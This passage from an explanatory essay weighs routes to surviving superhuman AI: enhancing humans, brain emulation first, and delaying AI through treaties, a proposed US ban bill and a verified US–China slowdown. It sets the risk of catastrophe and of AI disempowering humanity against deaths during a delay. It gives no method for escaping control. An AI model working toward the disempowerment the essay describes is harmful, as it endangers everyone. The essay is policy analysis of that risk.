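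Those are large benefits for one project, but the calculation assumes that enhanced people are certain to succeed. If they have a one-in-five chance, the benefits shrink to 1 point and 0.2 points. The same figures imply an 87% chance that AI arrives within the first 40 years in one case and a 99% chance in the other. They therefore support funding enhancement research without suggesting that enhanced people will come first.

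Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen would switch to working on adult enhancement if a very large project existed, but otherwise expects it to take decades. Nobody knows which changes would make an adult much more intelligent, and each experiment could take months or years. Genetics researchers, by contrast, can use the natural experiments that billions of living people already provide.

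### Emulations before other AI

Another version of the plan would have human minds running on computers before anyone builds an unfamiliar kind of superhuman mind. Bostrom examined three supposed advantages of this order and doubted each of them:

| Supposed advantage | Bostrom's doubt |
|---|---|
| People understand how human minds behave | They don't know how a modified emulation would behave, and designers could make an AI easier to understand |
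| Emulations would inherit human values | A rough copy might do useful work without inheriting them, and people are often not very nice |
| Growth would be slower and easier to control | It might not be slower, and slow growth could leave many rival powers with nobody in charge |

Emulations would probably go on to build other AI, so there would be two dangerous transitions instead of one. Suppose going straight to AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and creating emulations carries a 10% risk. The total risk with emulations would be 28%, slightly lower than going straight to AI, if they could cut the risk of the later move to AI to 20%, but 32.5%, which is higher, if they cut it only to 25%.

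*Superintelligence 27* lists the conditions under which Bostrom thought promoting emulation would be better:

- People are unlikely to solve the problem of controlling AI by themselves.
- The side effects worry you less. These are that emulation research might produce brain-inspired AI first, that there would be a second transition, and that many rival powers might emerge.
- Emulations and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time.
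- You would prefer superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

The condition about timing is the easiest to check, and it looks false in 2026. Schons expects a human emulation in the late 2040s at the earliest, while AI already does a growing share of AI research. Extra money for emulation could make it arrive before superhuman AI only if the two were already close in time, so this plan would also need a long delay to AI.

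### Proposals to delay AI

Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhancement can't run alongside AI development. They want a large number of enhanced researchers to have years or decades for the work, which is impossible in a race, so they think the AI companies have to shut down first. In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen treats a pause as the top priority but says people would still need a way out of the danger before the pause ended. They could use that time to work on enhancement.

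A delay this long would need every country able to build advanced AI to cooperate. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page from the book's website, calls for a treaty with monitoring and, as a last resort, military force against a country that pressed ahead. Vinge thought in 1993 that no ban could hold, because the advantages of automation were so great that forbidding it would only ensure somebody else got it first. Advanced AI now needs enormous data centres, which are much easier to find than individual programmers, so a ban looks more practical than it did then. It would become harder to enforce if researchers found ways to build such AI with fewer chips.

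In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most sweeping American bill. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence broadly, as any AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, and any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban such systems permanently and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. Violators could face 20 years in prison. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban.

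*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It had not become law by early December. The heads of some AI companies also want governments to do more, and *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes technology executives urging the United Nations to act. However, greater oversight would be much weaker than a ban lasting decades.

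The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, made a more moderate proposal in July. It wants the United States and China to agree on a slowdown that each can verify, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040. Companies would publish nearly everything about their systems except the trained models. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying that recommending the right policy is still good even if the audience probably won't listen.

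Even if the proposal succeeded completely, it would not give enhancement enough time. A child conceived in 2027 would be 12 in 2040, and the enhancement-first plan would need at least another 13 years. The proposal could still help with other safety work.

Bostrom now argues against waiting that long. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. It counts only the interests of people who already exist, all of whom will eventually die without a radical advance in medicine. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom's reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which is that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, the delays he finds best are mostly months or single-digit years. Longer delays make sense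 only if safety improves at a moderate pace, because very fast improvement soon leaves little to wait for, and with very slow improvement waiting achieves too little.

About 60 million people die each year, so roughly a fifth of those now alive would die during a 26-year wait to 2053. Suppose that superintelligence, if it went well, would have saved them. If building it now has a 50% chance of going well, then on this view waiting is better for people now alive only if it raises that chance above 62.5%. If the chance is already 80%, waiting would at best break even, and only if success in 2053 were certain.

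Counting future generations would favour waiting much more, because extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a delay would harm them much less. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom rejects Bostrom's conclusion and calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances, although he is 58 and so has more to lose from a long delay than most people. Yudkowsky's case for waiting doesn't depend on future generations. If building superintelligence now has only a 1% chance of going well, a 26-year wait is worthwhile even for people now alive as long as it raises that chance above 1.25%.
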